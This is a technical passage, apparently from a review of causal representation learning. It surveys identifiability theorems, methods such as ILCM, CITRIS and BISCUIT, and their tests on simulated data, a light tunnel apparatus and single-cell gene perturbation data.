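*Causal Component Analysis* (2023), by Wendong, Kekić and colleagues, introduced an intermediate problem of the same name, in which the learner knows the causal graph and has to find only the variables and their mechanisms. Knowing the intervention targets as well rules out models that assign an intervention to the wrong variable, which shortens the argument for two variables.

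As in the proof above, the log-densities of the original data and the data with the intervention on S₁ differ by a function of S₁ alone, so S₁ is a function of c₁. In the dataset with the perfect intervention on S₂, S₁ and S₂ are independent, and so are c₁ and c₂. For any fixed c₁, S₂ moves in one direction as c₂ increases, and the distribution of S₂ is the same for every c₁. The percentile argument for observed variables then shows that S₂ depends on c₂ alone.

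Nonlinear ICA is the special case where the graph is empty. No source has parents to cut off, so every intervention is perfect. All n sources can be identified from n + 1 datasets, the original and one changed dataset per source. The iVAE's theorem needs 2n + 1 when both the means and the variances change. One source can even go without an intervention, because the other n − 1 are identified and the last one must be independent of them. Unlike the iVAE's theorem, this result requires that exactly one source differ from the original data in each changed dataset, and that the learner know which one.

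Weak interventions are not sufficient even when the graph is known. Varıcı and colleagues report that, with one intervention per variable, the new mechanism must still differ from the original almost everywhere.

### Invariance without experiments

These arguments use the fact that most of the model stays the same between two datasets, so an experiment that disturbs everything at once could be useless for the proofs. The difference between the datasets doesn't have to come from an experiment. If the variance of U₁ is 1 in one country and 4 in another, the score difference is (0.75S₁, 0), just as if a researcher had raised the variance. A natural difference between hospitals could also satisfy all the proofs' conditions.

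A 2025 paper by Yao and colleagues builds a general framework on this idea. According to Varıcı and colleagues' summary, it treats methods that use interventions or multiple views as special cases of aligning a representation with known symmetries of the data. In the two-variable model, for example, an intervention on S₂ preserves the distribution of S₁, and an intervention on S₁ preserves the mechanism of S₂. A learner can require a code to have the same invariances.

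On this view, the invariances can identify a quantity, but calling it a causal variable requires a further assumption about why it changed. If only the noises change, an empty graph over the noises fits the data as well as the true model. A learner that treats every change as a perfect intervention will then infer the wrong graph, even if it identifies the noises correctly.

### From causal variables back to noises

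Most of the theorems identify causal variables and a graph. If each mechanism is increasing in its noise, we can then compute the noises from conditional percentiles, as in the section on observed causal variables.

The noises are easier to recover than the causal variables, because mixing a variable with its parents does not change its noise. Suppose S₁ is the parent of S₂, and the code contains S₁ and some function h(S₁, S₂) instead of S₂. For a fixed S₁, h either increases or decreases with S₂, so a case at the 31st percentile of S₂ among cases with the same S₁ is also at the 31st percentile of h (or at the 69th, if h decreases). The noise recovered from h is therefore the same as the noise of S₂, up to an elementwise function.

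This also works in larger graphs if each entry mixes only one variable with its parents. The entries for a variable's ancestors then jointly determine those ancestors' values. Conditioning on all of these entries has the same effect as conditioning on the parents, because the other ancestors add no information once the parents are known. So the learner needs only the ancestor relations, not every arrow. For someone who wants a code of noises, the weaker results in the table for linear mixing and the result for general environments are nearly as useful as the exact ones.

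The learner still cannot answer every causal question from the code. A learner who has only h(S₁, S₂) may be unable to carry out do(S₂ = 0), because the value of h that corresponds to S₂ = 0 depends on S₁ in an unknown way.

### Imperfect interventions

Suppose an experiment weakens the effect of S₁ on S₂ from 2 to 0.5. As in the previous section, the mixing function can absorb a constant part of this effect. Replacing S₂ with S₂ − 0.5S₁ leaves coefficients of 1.5 and 0, so the experiment looks like a perfect intervention. The data show that S₁ is upstream, since no constant removes the effect in both datasets. However, they do not determine S₂.

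Buchholz and colleagues point out that in linear models this problem persists even if the mixing function is linear. Imperfect interventions identify which variables are ancestors of which, but not the coefficients or the full graph. Their analysis has to exclude interventions that change only the noise of a variable with parents, because those never reveal the arrows from its parents.

Nonlinear mechanisms help because they make an intervention change the score differently for each parent. Varıcı and colleagues can recover the graph of the chain S₁ → S₂ → S₃ from imperfect interventions if the mechanisms are sufficiently nonlinear and the mixing function is linear. S₁ has no arrow to S₂'s child S₃, so it is not a surrounding parent of S₂, and the data identify S₂ without any mixing. S₃ has no children, so its parent S₂ counts as surrounding and may remain mixed with it.

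### Several targets at once

A drug may affect several latent variables, and the learner may not know which. Ng and colleagues use the term "general environments" for datasets in which the changes may be perfect or imperfect and may have one or several targets, with no information about the targets. Their main theorem assumes faithfulness and additive noise models with normal noises.

The method finds the causal order from third derivatives of the log-density. Let S₁ := U₁ and S₂ := S₁² + U₂, with standard normal noises. Up to a constant, the log-density is

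−S₁²/2 − (S₂ − S₁²)²/2

Differentiating twice with respect to S₂ gives −1, which is constant. Differentiating twice with respect to S₁ gives −1 + 2S₂ − 6S₁², which varies with both variables. In general, a variable without children appears only in its own mechanism, where it enters quadratically, so its second derivative is always constant. The method identifies such a variable, takes its neighbours as its parents, and repeats this on the remaining variables.

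An unknown mixing function distorts these derivatives, so they are not directly available. Ng and colleagues therefore need enough datasets for the first, second and third derivatives to change in linearly independent ways. Their formula requires at least 8 datasets for two variables joined by an arrow and at least 14 for a chain of three. Von Kügelgen and colleagues need only 3 datasets for two variables, but they assume single perfect interventions and a genericity condition.

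Linear mechanisms cannot satisfy these conditions, because all their third derivatives are zero. A second theorem allows the size of the noise to depend on the parents, but still requires the noise to be normal. Ng and colleagues tested their method on three simulated variables with two graphs, and it found the right structure in both cases. This supports the theory but provides little evidence about larger graphs or non-normal noises.

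### Missing targets and hidden common causes

The theorems that recover every variable require an intervention on every variable, at least when the targets are separate. If only S₁ is ever a target, S₂ can be replaced by any function h(S₁, S₂) that is invertible in S₂. For example, the noise S₂ − 2S₁ fits both datasets with an empty graph. As before, this does not prevent the recovery of U₂. But if variables that are never targets can mix with each other, their noises cannot be recovered either. For example, if two independent standard normal variables have no causes or effects among the others and no experiment changes them, the 45-degree rotation again fits the data.

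Two sufficiently different perfect interventions on one variable identify that variable, even if there are no experiments on the other variables. With linear mixing and one intervention, Varıcı and colleagues can separate a variable from its parents only if they have already identified the parents.

All the theorems in the table also assume independent noises, an assumption that a hidden common cause violates. In the earlier example, S₁ := T + W₁ and S₂ := 2S₁ + T + W₂, T is a hidden common cause because the observation X depends only on S₁ and S₂. Regressing S₂ on S₁ gives a slope of 2.5 in the original data but 2 when an experimenter sets S₁ at random, so a single intervention appears to change the mechanisms of both S₁ and S₂.

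The argument for pairs of perfect interventions still holds in this case. The rest of the system responds to a value of S₁ in the same way whichever distribution the experimenter draws it from, so the densities still differ only by a function of S₁. A learned model that allows dependent noises can therefore recover both variables. Comparing the interventions with the original data then gives arrows in both directions between S₁ and S₂. No graph without cycles allows this, so the learner can tell that there is a common cause. The data with random S₁ also give the correct coefficient, and therefore the correct noise S₂ − 2S₁ = T + W₂, whereas the autoencoder with independent codes got the coefficient wrong.

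If X contains enough information about T, one could instead add T to the model as another latent variable. Von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that adding common causes in this way can make the model very large.

### How much data the methods need

The theorems assume that the learner knows each distribution exactly. Varıcı and colleagues measured the effect of dropping this assumption by running their algorithms on simulated data with both exact and estimated scores. The table shows averages for five latent variables unless stated otherwise. The quadratic and neural-network models with linear mixing use 50,000 samples per dataset, and the score estimates with nonlinear mixing use 30,000.

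| Latent model and mixing | MCC, exact scores | MCC, estimated | Graph error, exact | Graph error, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, linear mixing (50,000 samples) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Quadratic, linear mixing | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 2.62 |
| Neural network, linear mixing | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 4.27 |
| Quadratic, one nonlinear layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 4.50 |
| Quadratic, one nonlinear layer, eight variables | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 12.9 |

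The first row is easy because the scores of normally distributed data have a known formula with few parameters. In the other rows, estimating the scores causes most of the error, and this harms the graph estimates more than the variable estimates. The true graphs have 5 arrows on average for five variables and 14 for eight, so an empty graph would have average errors of 5 and 14. The estimated graphs in the last three rows are therefore only slightly better than an empty graph.

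Even these tests helped the learner somewhat, since with one nonlinear layer the encoder already had the correct form. When Varıcı and colleagues mixed five variables with a three-layer network and trained a general encoder, the MCC averaged 0.54 over five runs. Some of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 may be harmless, because the MCC penalizes elementwise distortions that the theorem allows. For example, a standard normal variable S has a correlation of only 0.79 with S³ + 0.1S.

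Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoided estimating scores by fitting a separate invertible network for every possible graph and choice of targets. They tested this with two variables on 50 simulated data-generating processes. In most cases the correct model had the highest likelihood on held-out data, and only the correct model recovered the variables with an MCC close to 1. However, the number of graphs and possible targets grows so quickly that this search is infeasible even for a moderate number of variables.

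## What do observations before and after an intervention add?

A paired dataset contains two observations of each case, one before and one after an intervention. The intervention sets one variable to a new value and leaves the noises of all the other variables unchanged. In the two-variable model, the case U = (1, −0.5) has S = (1, 1.5), and do(S₁ = 0) changes S to S′ = (0, −0.5), the counterfactual from the first section. The learner sees only X = g(S) and X′ = g(S′), and does not know which variable the intervention targeted.

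### Pairs with independent factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studies pairs of images whose factors do not influence one another. Its model draws all the factors independently and renders the first image. It then redraws k randomly chosen factors, keeps the others unchanged, and renders the second image.

Pairs of observations from before and after an intervention can rule out the rotated code, which independence alone could not exclude. If U₁ falls from 1 to 0 and U₂ stays at −0.5, only one entry of the true code changes, while both entries of the rotated code change, from (0.354, −1.061) to (−0.354, −0.354). A learner who knows that only one entry should change (k = 1) can therefore reject the rotated code.

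Their theorem guarantees that the factors can be identified up to permutation and elementwise functions. It assumes continuous distributions, a smooth and smoothly invertible mixing function, and a known, fixed k. It also assumes that each factor has some chance of being the only one unchanged in both of two randomly drawn pairs, which rules out two factors that always change together.

In practice, an autoencoder encodes both images and measures, for each entry of the code, how far apart the two encoder distributions are. It treats the entries with the smallest differences as unchanged and replaces each with an average over the two images before decoding. If k is unknown, the cutoff for treating an entry as unchanged is halfway between the largest and smallest differences. This works only if some factors stayed the same.

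Locatello and colleagues trained more than 15,000 models on five datasets, one of which consisted of photographs of a real robot arm. The models reliably learned disentangled codes, and the researchers could select good models without labels, unlike in the earlier study of unpaired images.

### The theorem for causal variables

Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, extended the result to any unknown graph without cycles. They assume that:

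- the causal variables and their noises are real numbers, and each mechanism is smooth and smoothly invertible in its noise;
- the mixing function is smooth and smoothly invertible;
- the noises are independent, and faithfulness holds;
- every intervention is perfect, has at most one target and draws the new value at random;
- every variable is the target in some of the pairs, and some pairs have no intervention.

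Two models that satisfy these assumptions generate the same distribution of pairs exactly when they are equivalent. Equivalent models have the same graph, causal variables and mechanisms up to permutation and elementwise functions.

The proof compares two models that fit the data. Let φ be the map from the first model's causal variables to the second's, which applies the first model's mixing function to produce an observation and then applies the inverse of the second model's mixing function.

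1. Match the interventions. With n variables, a pair (S, S′) has 2n coordinates, but an intervention on a given target adds only one new random value to the original n. Each target therefore confines its pairs to a surface with n + 1 dimensions. In the two-variable model, pairs with target S₂ satisfy S′₁ = S₁, and pairs with target S₁ satisfy S′₂ − 2S′₁ = S₂ − 2S₁. The surfaces overlap with probability zero, so φ must map each surface of the first model onto one surface of the second. This matches the targets.
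2. Show that φ acts on each variable separately. After a perfect intervention on Sᵢ, its new value is independent of everything before the intervention. The same holds for the matching variable in the second model. By the percentile argument, a smooth function that turns one real variable into another with a fixed distribution cannot vary with the old values. The matching variable therefore depends on Sᵢ alone.
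3. Compare the graphs. An intervention on Sᵢ affects exactly the variables downstream of it, so φ preserves ancestors. The noises then also match one to one, and comparing the mechanisms shows which ancestors are direct parents.

### Noise encodings

When S₁ influences S₂, an intervention on S₁ changes both causal variables, which makes it hard to find the target by counting changes. Brehmer and colleagues solve this by using noises as the code. Let s be the solution function, their name for the reduced form f_RF. The noise encodings before and after the intervention are

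e = s⁻¹(S) and e′ = s⁻¹(S′)

Before the intervention, e equals the true noises. After it, e′ contains the noises that would have produced the new state under the *original* mechanisms. For do(S₂ = 0), the new state is S′ = (1, 0). Inverting the original mechanisms gives e′₁ = 1 and e′₂ = 0 − 2 × 1 = −2, so the encoding changes from (1, −0.5) to (1, −2).

| Code | Before | After do(S₁ = 0) | After do(S₂ = 0) |
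|---|---|---|---|
| Causal variables | (1, 1.5) | (0, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Noise encoding | (1, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (1, −2) |
| Rotated noises | (0.354, −1.061) | (−0.354, −0.354) | (−0.707, −2.121) |

An intervention changes only the target's entry in the noise encoding. If Sᵢ is not the target, its mechanism and noise stay the same. Its parents may have new values, but inverting the mechanism with those values gives back the old noise. The target's entry changes with probability 1.

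This pattern is enough to identify the noises. Suppose there is another smooth, invertible code in which each intervention also changes exactly one entry. Moving e₁ while holding e₂ fixed then affects one entry of that code, and moving e₂ affects the other, so each entry is a function of a single noise. The argument requires interventions that can move each noise over its whole range, but it does not require independent noises or perfect interventions.

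Identification fails more easily for the causal variables than for the noises. The appendix to *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* contains two counterexamples. In the first, interventions may depend on the target's parents. Replacing S₂ with S₁ + S₂ and adjusting the mechanisms then gives another model that fits the pairs equally well. In the second, the causal variables are angles, with S₂ := S₁ + U₂ around a circle, and interventions set the target to a uniformly random angle. Subtracting S₁ from such an angle leaves it uniformly random, so a model with S₂ − S₁ as its second variable and no arrow between the variables fits too. In both counterexamples, the competing models have the same noises and differ only in their causal variables, so these failures don't matter for a code made up of noises.

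Pairs also help when the model omits a common cause, as long as that cause stays fixed within each pair. In the earlier example with a hidden T, a pair in which S₁ falls by 1 and S₂ falls by 2 shows that the coefficient is 2, not 2.5.

### The implicit latent causal model

The implicit latent causal model (ILCM) of Brehmer and colleagues is a variational autoencoder whose latent code is the noise encoding. It processes observations in pairs, one from before an intervention and one from after.

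1. The noise encoder maps each image to a mean and a standard deviation for every entry.
2. The intervention encoder guesses the target from how much the means differ. The log-probability of target i is a + b|Δᵢ| + c|Δᵢ|², up to normalization, where Δᵢ is the change in entry i and b and c are positive, learned numbers.
3. For each entry that is not the target, the model replaces both values with the same weighted average. A wrong guess therefore removes a real difference between the images and worsens the reconstruction.
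4. The decoder reconstructs both images from the two encodings.

The prior makes all targets equally likely and gives e independent standard normal entries. Entries outside the target must stay equal. The new value of the target's entry has the density

p(e′ᵢ | e) = p̃(sᵢ(e′ᵢ; e)) · |∂sᵢ/∂e′ᵢ|

where p̃ is the standard normal density and sᵢ is a learned function that may also depend on the other entries of e. The derivative accounts for the stretching by sᵢ.

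The model learns causal structure through this prior. Under the perfect intervention S₂ := V, with V standard normal, the new noise encoding is e′₂ = V − 2e₁, whose distribution shifts with e₁. To turn it into a standard normal that does not shift, the function s₂ = e′₂ + 2e₁ has to add 2e₁ back. Applied to the original noises, the same function gives U₂ + 2U₁ = S₂, so the network has learned the second row of the reduced form from how interventions disturb the noises. In the experiments, sᵢ was affine in e′ᵢ, with a slope and offset that neural networks computed from the other entries.

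Brehmer and colleagues also built an explicit version, whose code consists of causal variables and whose prior contains a graph. It worked on simple datasets but often got stuck at a wrong graph. The graph can't be learned without good variables, which in turn require a good graph. The ILCM has no discrete graph, so it can't get stuck at a wrong one, and its training can postpone the causal part. It starts with a short warm-up as an ordinary variational autoencoder, then trains the noise and intervention encoders with a flat density for the target's new value, and then switches on the solution functions. Training the encoders before switching on the solution functions improved the results substantially, which makes sense if sparse changes alone can identify the noises. A final stage infers a causal order and stops each sᵢ from using entries later in that order.

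One can obtain a graph by running a standard causal discovery algorithm on the learned variables and inferred targets, or by testing which inputs each learned mechanism depends on.

### Results from 2022

Brehmer and colleagues tested the ILCM on three simulated datasets. The first had two variables and two-dimensional observations. The second, an adaptation of Causal3DIdent, had images of an object under a spotlight. Its causal variables were two hues and the spotlight's position, and it used six causal graphs. They created the third, CausalCircuit, for the paper. It shows a robot arm that can press three lights, and a light tends to be on if the arm presses it or if the lights that affect it are on.

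The main comparison was with a model that used the same pairs but assumed independent factors. Scores are DCI disentanglement against the causal variables.

| Dataset | ILCM | Independent factors | Target accuracy, both models | Graph error, ILCM | Graph error, independent factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Causal3DIdent | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.67 |
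| CausalCircuit | 0.97 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0 | 5.00 |

(The graph errors are structural Hamming distances with the standard discovery algorithm. The test of learned mechanisms found the right graph in seven of the eight cases.)

The independent-factor model very probably recovered the noises and scored low because the test compared them with causal variables. It found the intervention targets as accurately as the ILCM did, as a code of exact noises would, and its scores also match those of such a code. In the two-variable dataset, S₁ is standard normal, and S₂ equals 0.3S₁² + 0.6S₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The first noise then accounts for 46% of the variance of S₂ and the second for 54%. If we use these shares as the importance weights in DCI, a perfect noise code scores 0.35 for disentanglement and 0.50 for completeness, the same as the model's measured scores. The ILCM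 also mapped the noises to causal variables.

The ILCM performed worse outside these settings. On linear models with random graphs and a simple rotation as the mixing function, it reliably separated up to about 10 variables, but beyond that it recovered both the variables and the graphs less accurately. It also had difficulty when the lights in CausalCircuit were either on or off instead of varying in brightness. Discrete variables violate the theorem's assumptions because no smooth invertible function maps continuous noise to two states.

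### Do such pairs exist?

A true pair is a case and its own counterfactual, but nobody can run the same case twice. For example, sequencing a cell's genes usually destroys the cell, so researchers cannot measure it again after suppressing a gene. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023) therefore describe the data in this line of work as "counterfactual observations" in *BISCUIT*.

A single before-and-after pair in which S₁ changes sign would distinguish the two earlier models, which agree under every intervention but give different counterfactuals. No amount of unpaired data could do this. Assuming that such pairs are available therefore removes much of the difficulty.

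Simulators can supply observations before and after an intervention. *Do-JEPA* (2026) trains a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, on simulated branches that share their state and noise. Training requires knowing the intervention and what it is compared with, but not the intervention's direct target. The method learns how effects spread through the observed scenes, but the paper does not claim to identify the mechanism behind them.

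Outside simulators, the usual suggestion is that video of an agent acting may come close to providing the required pairs of observations. Between two nearby frames of a robot arm, for example, some joints move and others don't. Brehmer and colleagues offer this as motivation but call their setting "currently far from practical", because real frames are unlikely to preserve the noises exactly.

Small drifts in the noises may be tolerable. Suppose that U₁ drifts from 1 to 0.9 during do(S₂ = 0). The encoding goes from (1, −0.5) to (0.9, −1.8), so the second entry still changes much more than the first. If the noises drift as much as the intervention moves its target, this difference disappears. Effects that take several frames to appear cause a different error, because the second frame then shows only part of the change.

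Agents also choose their actions in response to what they see, which makes their interventions imperfect. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) describes a mixture in which an agent follows an expert policy with probability 1 − σ and acts at random with probability σ. The mixture weakens the influence of the expert's unobserved intentions, but the action still depends on the state unless σ = 1. Even if its frames were perfect pairs, video of such an agent would not generally identify the causal variables, by the first counterexample above, though it could still identify the noises.

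*Implicit Causal Representation Learning via Switchable Mechanisms* (Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Gharaee and colleagues, 2024) adapts implicit models to imperfect interventions by adding a variable that switches between mechanisms. The paper reports consistent improvements over its baselines. The counterexample still applies to unrestricted mechanisms, so any guarantee requires further assumptions.

### Modelling time explicitly

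Temporal methods let every variable receive new noise at each step, instead of treating two frames as one case. In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) assume that each causal variable depends only on variables in the previous frame and on its own new noise. The learner knows which variables an intervention targeted at each step, but not their new values. Interventions may be imperfect, and a causal variable may have several dimensions, such as a position in space.

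CITRIS assigns each entry of the code to one causal variable or to a leftover group. The prior for each variable's entries can depend on the previous frame and on that variable's target label, but not on the other labels. This identifies the part of each variable that interventions affect, provided that no target label is a function of another. Two variables may be impossible to separate if they are always targeted together or never targeted.

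The identified part can be smaller than expected. For example, suppose a ball moves freely inside one of two boxes and changes boxes only through an intervention, which preserves its position relative to the box. The method can attribute the choice of box to the intervened variable, but it assigns the relative position to the leftover group.

On rendered videos of a teapot, the best version of CITRIS predicted the causal variables with an average R² of 0.98, compared with 0.78 for the best iVAE variant, which also received the target labels. Its average R² with the most strongly related wrong variable was 0.01, compared with 0.21. Lippe and colleagues drew the factors independently for this test, so correlations between them could not inflate the scores. (CITRIS later failed on a simple optical system, according to *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*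 (2025).)

Under the assumption that all effects take at least one frame, it makes little difference whether a code recovers the noises or the causal variables. Given the previous frame, each variable is a function of its own noise alone, so the two codes differ only by elementwise functions. With faster effects, S₂ again depends on S₁ within a frame. A successor, iCITRIS, allows such effects but requires perfect interventions, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) points out that when effects occur within a frame, a code can predict video well without separating the causal variables.

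BISCUIT does not need target labels. It uses an observed action, such as a robot's movement, and assumes that the action affects each variable through an unknown on–off switch. Suppose that two variables have normal noise with equal variances, and that each switch raises its own variable's mean by 1. Each true variable then has two possible means. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first variable has three possible means (0, 0.71 and 1.41), which a single switch cannot produce. The switch assumption therefore excludes this rotation, which the iVAE's theorem allows when only the means of normal noises change.

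The switches must follow different patterns. In addition, either the change in log-density must be curved, as when an action changes a variance, or the effects must depend on the previous state in sufficiently different ways. Under these conditions, as few as ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions can be enough to identify K variables, or five actions for ten variables. Lippe and colleagues found that BISCUIT identified the variables in three simulated datasets inspired by robotics, though it still assumes that variables don't affect each other within a frame.

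*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) extends the use of actions to models that predict the code of the next frame instead of its pixels, and studies when actions identify the latent states of these models. In simulations where actions changed both the means and the variances of the transitions, the mean correlation between the learned and true states rose from 0.857 with five actions to 0.959 with fifty. The simulations were designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

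*Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) applies a temporal model to cell biology and tests it on short sequences built from Causal3DIdent. The test uses nonlinear regression to predict the true factors from the code, which can succeed even if the code mixes those factors.

*Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) does not require before-and-after pairs. Instead, the learner must know in advance which variables exist, which one each intervention targets and what value it sets. This information amounts to a label for the targeted variable.

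## Do the methods work on measured data?

Most of the scores so far come from simulators built to satisfy the theorems' assumptions. A method can fail on data from an instrument for several reasons. The code may not be identifiable, in which case more data would not help. The code may be identifiable but training misses it because the sample is too small or the optimizer gets stuck, which is a failure of estimation. Or the instrument may violate an assumption, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. A bad score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, so the most useful experiments are those where the true variables are known.

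### A light tunnel with known inputs

Gamella, Bing and Runge ran such an experiment in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025). Their apparatus is a long box with a light source at one end. The light passes through two rotating polarizing filters to a camera, and sensors measure the light's intensity, the current the source draws and the filters' angles. A computer sets the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. These five inputs are the causal variables, so their true values are always known.

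The researchers drew the inputs from causal models they had designed to match each method's assumptions, so only the mixing function is real, and it is simple. Pixel values rise almost linearly with the brightness settings until the camera saturates, and the filters, set at angles θ₁ and θ₂, dim the image by a factor that depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂). This factor contains only the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filter frames form a ring in the image that reveals each angle. A small network trained with labels predicted the inputs from new images with an R² of 0.976 on one dataset and 0.914 on another, so the images contain the information the methods need.

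As a control, Gamella and colleagues replaced the tunnel with a noiseless simulator. It computes sensor readings from physical formulas and generates images with a small neural network trained on real images. They ran three methods on data from both the tunnel and the simulator, with five random initializations each.

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues proposed their contrastive method alongside the theorem for linear latent models with normal noises and a general mixing function. The method used 10,000 images of the undisturbed system and, for each input, 10,000 images under an intervention on that input. CITRIS, the temporal method from the previous section, trained on 80,000 consecutive frames, with the target of every intervention provided.

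| Method and score | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: graph error | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the right variable | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a wrong variable | 0.620 | 0.636 |

(The graph error here counts a reversed arrow as two mistakes. The learned graphs also received the true number of arrows, which a user would not know.)

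The contrastive method did fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where each initialization gave a very different graph. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to measurement noise. The lights flicker 2,000 times a second, and the sensors add noise whose relative strength depends on the filters. The method assumes a noiseless mixing function, but it has to detect interventions through this noise and may lack the statistical power to do so. This explanation is plausible, but the simulated images also smooth out the fine reflections from the filter frames. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would show which difference matters.

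CITRIS failed on both versions, so noise cannot be the main reason. By contrast, it reached an R² of 0.98 on rendered videos of a teapot. Gamella and colleagues left out a model-selection step from the original work because it requires the true factors, but they saw no sign in the training scores that this made the result worse. They could not determine which part of the method fails.

The third method, by Yao, Xu and colleagues, takes several measurements of the same event and learns what they have in common. For example, the camera image and the light sensors both depend on the three colours, and the camera image and each angle sensor both depend on the angle that sensor measures. The method recovered the colours with R² values of about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, even though different colour settings can give similar sensor readings, which violates one of its assumptions. It did much worse on the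 angles, with R² values mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, although each angle sensor measures its angle almost directly.

This looks like an estimation failure. The same image encoder reached an R² of 0.993 on the angles when trained with labels, so it was large enough and the information was available. The method did little better on noiseless simulated data. Gamella and colleagues are more cautious and attribute the failures of this method and CITRIS to some combination of violated assumptions and poor optimization.

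They had first reproduced experiments from the original papers and consulted the developers of two of the methods, and a search over settings did not change the overall result. However, the contrastive method failed whenever the noises of the causal model had a nonzero mean, which in theory should be harmless because a general mixing function can absorb a constant shift.

### How small violations can undo a theorem

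Real data never satisfy an assumption exactly, so a useful theorem should still hold approximately when an assumption is slightly wrong. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, show that some identifiability results lack this property, including theorems that require a polynomial or piecewise linear mixing function. Such functions can approximate any continuous invertible function as closely as one likes, so for every wrong solution outside the class, a function inside it is nearly the same and generates nearly the same data. The theorem therefore rules out the wrong solution only when the data distribution is known exactly.

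Buchholz and Schölkopf demonstrate the problem with two normal latent variables. The mixing function rotates each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, which leaves the distribution unchanged. They approximate this rotation with a piecewise linear function, and in theory the data identify the latent variables up to a linear map. They then trained a variational autoencoder starting from the true encoder and decoder, so a bad starting point cannot explain what followed. Training moved away from the true solution and ended at a simple rotation or reflection of the data, because the evidence for the true code was too weak to overcome the network's bias toward simple functions.

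Identification is more robust for mixing functions that preserve small distances, called local isometries. Their Jacobians have orthogonal columns of length 1, and they cannot approximate arbitrary functions. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that if the mixing function is close to a local isometry, one can recover the latent variables up to a linear map and a small error. If the latent variables are also independent and non-Gaussian, linear ICA can then approximately undo the linear map. The result does not cover dependent latent variables or finite samples.

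It also offers little help with the noises of an SCM that has strong causal effects. Even if the map from causal variables to images in the two-variable model is an isometry, the map from noises to images is far from one, because it stretches one direction by a factor of 2.4 and shrinks another to 0.41 times its length.

*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) studies models whose assumed structure is partly wrong. If the perturbation this causes stays below a threshold, the data still identify the relevant subspaces of the latent variables exactly. Otherwise, a second theorem bounds the error.

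### Gene perturbations in single cells

Biologists can change the activity of a chosen gene in a cell, record which gene they targeted, and measure the expression of thousands of genes in that cell. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) explains why such data count as interventional. Nobody knows the true latent variables for these data.

*Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues, 2023) applies the noise-code proposal to these data. Its model is the chain of encoder, SCM and decoder described earlier, with an unperturbed cell as the input. To simulate a perturbation, the SCM shifts the mechanism of one causal variable and passes the effect on to the variables downstream. Training compares the population of simulated perturbed cells with the real cells that received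 the same perturbation.

The dataset has 8,907 unperturbed and 99,590 perturbed cells, with measurements of 5,000 genes. Experimenters activated one or two of 105 genes in each perturbed cell. Zhang and colleagues trained their model only on unperturbed cells and cells with single perturbations, then predicted the effects of 112 double perturbations. The average R² was 0.98 over all genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that changed most. For some pairs, the model generated the wrong subpopulation of cells.

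The first number is less impressive than it seems, because most genes hardly respond to a perturbation and a method can score well just by reproducing the normal state of the cell. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later compared eight very different methods on the same dataset, and all of them had an R² between 0.94 and 0.99 on double perturbations. A nearest-neighbour method reached 0.984.

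Simple baselines are also hard to beat on other scores. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models, including five large pretrained ones, and none outperformed the baselines (*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*). *Systema* found that, on ten datasets, averages over perturbed cells predict unseen perturbations about as well as established methods. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as unsettled for the pretrained models because they do better on some newer measures.

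Jiang and colleagues compared their own model, PerturbedVAE, with a baseline that adds the effects of the two single perturbations. The baseline had a slightly lower root mean squared error (0.442 versus 0.449) but a negative R², while PerturbedVAE's R² was 0.984. On the same data with the same averaging, a lower squared error means a higher R², so the two scores must average over cells or genes differently. If the effects mostly add up, correct predictions for pairs of genes are weak evidence that a model has found the right causal variables.

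The learned graphs can also be checked against known biology. Zhang and colleagues began with 105 latent variables, one per targeted gene, and reduced the number until every variable was the target of some perturbation, which left seven groups of genes. They ran the model several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. Two of its arrows, from DUSP9 to MAPK1 and to ETS2, agree with earlier biological work. PerturbedVAE's graph also contains known relations, such as one from TP73 to CDKN1A, though Jiang and colleagues do not present this as a comprehensive validation. A few correct arrows are some evidence for a graph, but to judge how good it is, one would also need to know how many arrows are wrong and how many a random graph would get right.

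The theorems do not settle whether the methods work on measured data either. Zhang and colleagues assume a polynomial mixing function, one of the fragile cases above, and an intervention on every latent variable. Even under these assumptions, their theorem identifies the graph and the grouping of the perturbations, but not the individual causal variables. Jiang and colleagues point out that experiments perturb only a small part of the cell, so the code can mix the effects of perturbations with the much larger background variation.

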